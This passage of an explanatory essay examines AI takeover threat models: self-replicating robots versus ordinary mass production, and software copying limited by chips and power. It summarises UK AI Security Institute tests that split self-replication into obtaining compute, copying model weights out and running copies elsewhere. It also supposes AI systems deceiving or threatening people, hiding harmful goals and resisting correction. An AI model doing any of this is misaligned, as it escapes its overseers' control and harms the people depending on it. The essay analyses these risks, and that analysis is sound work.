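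This claim is about when a takeover could happen, not how likely it is. Building factories quickly doesn't give an AI system a reason to turn against anyone, so the scenario needs a separate argument that AI would have harmful goals and be able to hide them or resist correction. Faster growth would also give people more resources for inspection and defence, as long as the machines they relied on still obeyed them. Any one AI system would have more difficulty taking control if thousands of factories used unrelated systems than if they all used the same one.

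Slow industrial growth wouldn't guarantee safety either. Even without robots, an AI system might get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. People could lose control long before machines could manage without them, although the AI would still depend on their cooperation. Davidson and Hadshar are probably right that faster growth would shorten the time available to prevent a takeover. How much this matters depends on whether AI systems would attempt one, which estimates of doubling times don't show.

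### Large numbers from ordinary factories

Harm on a large scale doesn't require self-replication. If one machine started a population that doubled every six months, there would be about a million machines after ten years, and ordinary factories making 100,000 a year would produce as many in the same time. The world already makes about 16 million drones a year without self-replication.

Self-replicating robots differ from ordinary ones mainly in how people could stop them. Closing the factories ends the growth of an ordinary robot population, whereas a single surviving replicator could restart growth. But closing a factory doesn't stop the robots it has already delivered. If a million robots use the same software, a bad update or a successful intruder could affect all of them within hours.

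Phoenix and Drexler similarly thought in 2004 that weapons would be easier to build than free-living replicators and would attract more investment, so the danger was better discussed as a matter of arms control. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from competition between states. The same applies to robots today. Their inability to reproduce shouldn't reassure us if governments are buying them in huge numbers.

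### Software that copies itself

A computer program can copy itself without mining materials, making chips or assembling hardware, as computer viruses have done for decades. In von Neumann's terms, the program is a description and the computer is machinery that already exists. Copying an AI model's files produces another description, but the copy can't do anything without a suitable computer to run on.

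The supply of chips and power limits the number of working copies. Suppose each copy of a large model needs eight specialised chips and 10 kilowatts of power. A million copies running at once would then need eight million chips and 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Copying the files faster wouldn't help if the chips were already in use. An AI system could spread quickly across computers that people had already built and kept powered, but after that it could grow only as fast as people or other machines built more.

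The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested some of the skills this would take. In results published in 2025, it divided self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's files out of a computer, and setting up a working copy elsewhere. The leading models of the time could do many of these tasks, at least in simpler forms, but had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably over time.

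The tests measured the skills separately and in controlled conditions, so they don't show that a model could carry out the whole process against defenders, or that it would try. But models have improved greatly since then, so the results no longer reflect what AI can do.

Software that has spread could be difficult to shut down, since the people hosting it might not know it was there. It would still use electricity and computers that belong to somebody, and the owners could switch it off if they found it. That would change only if the software also controlled the power stations and chip factories it depended on, and the machines that kept them running.
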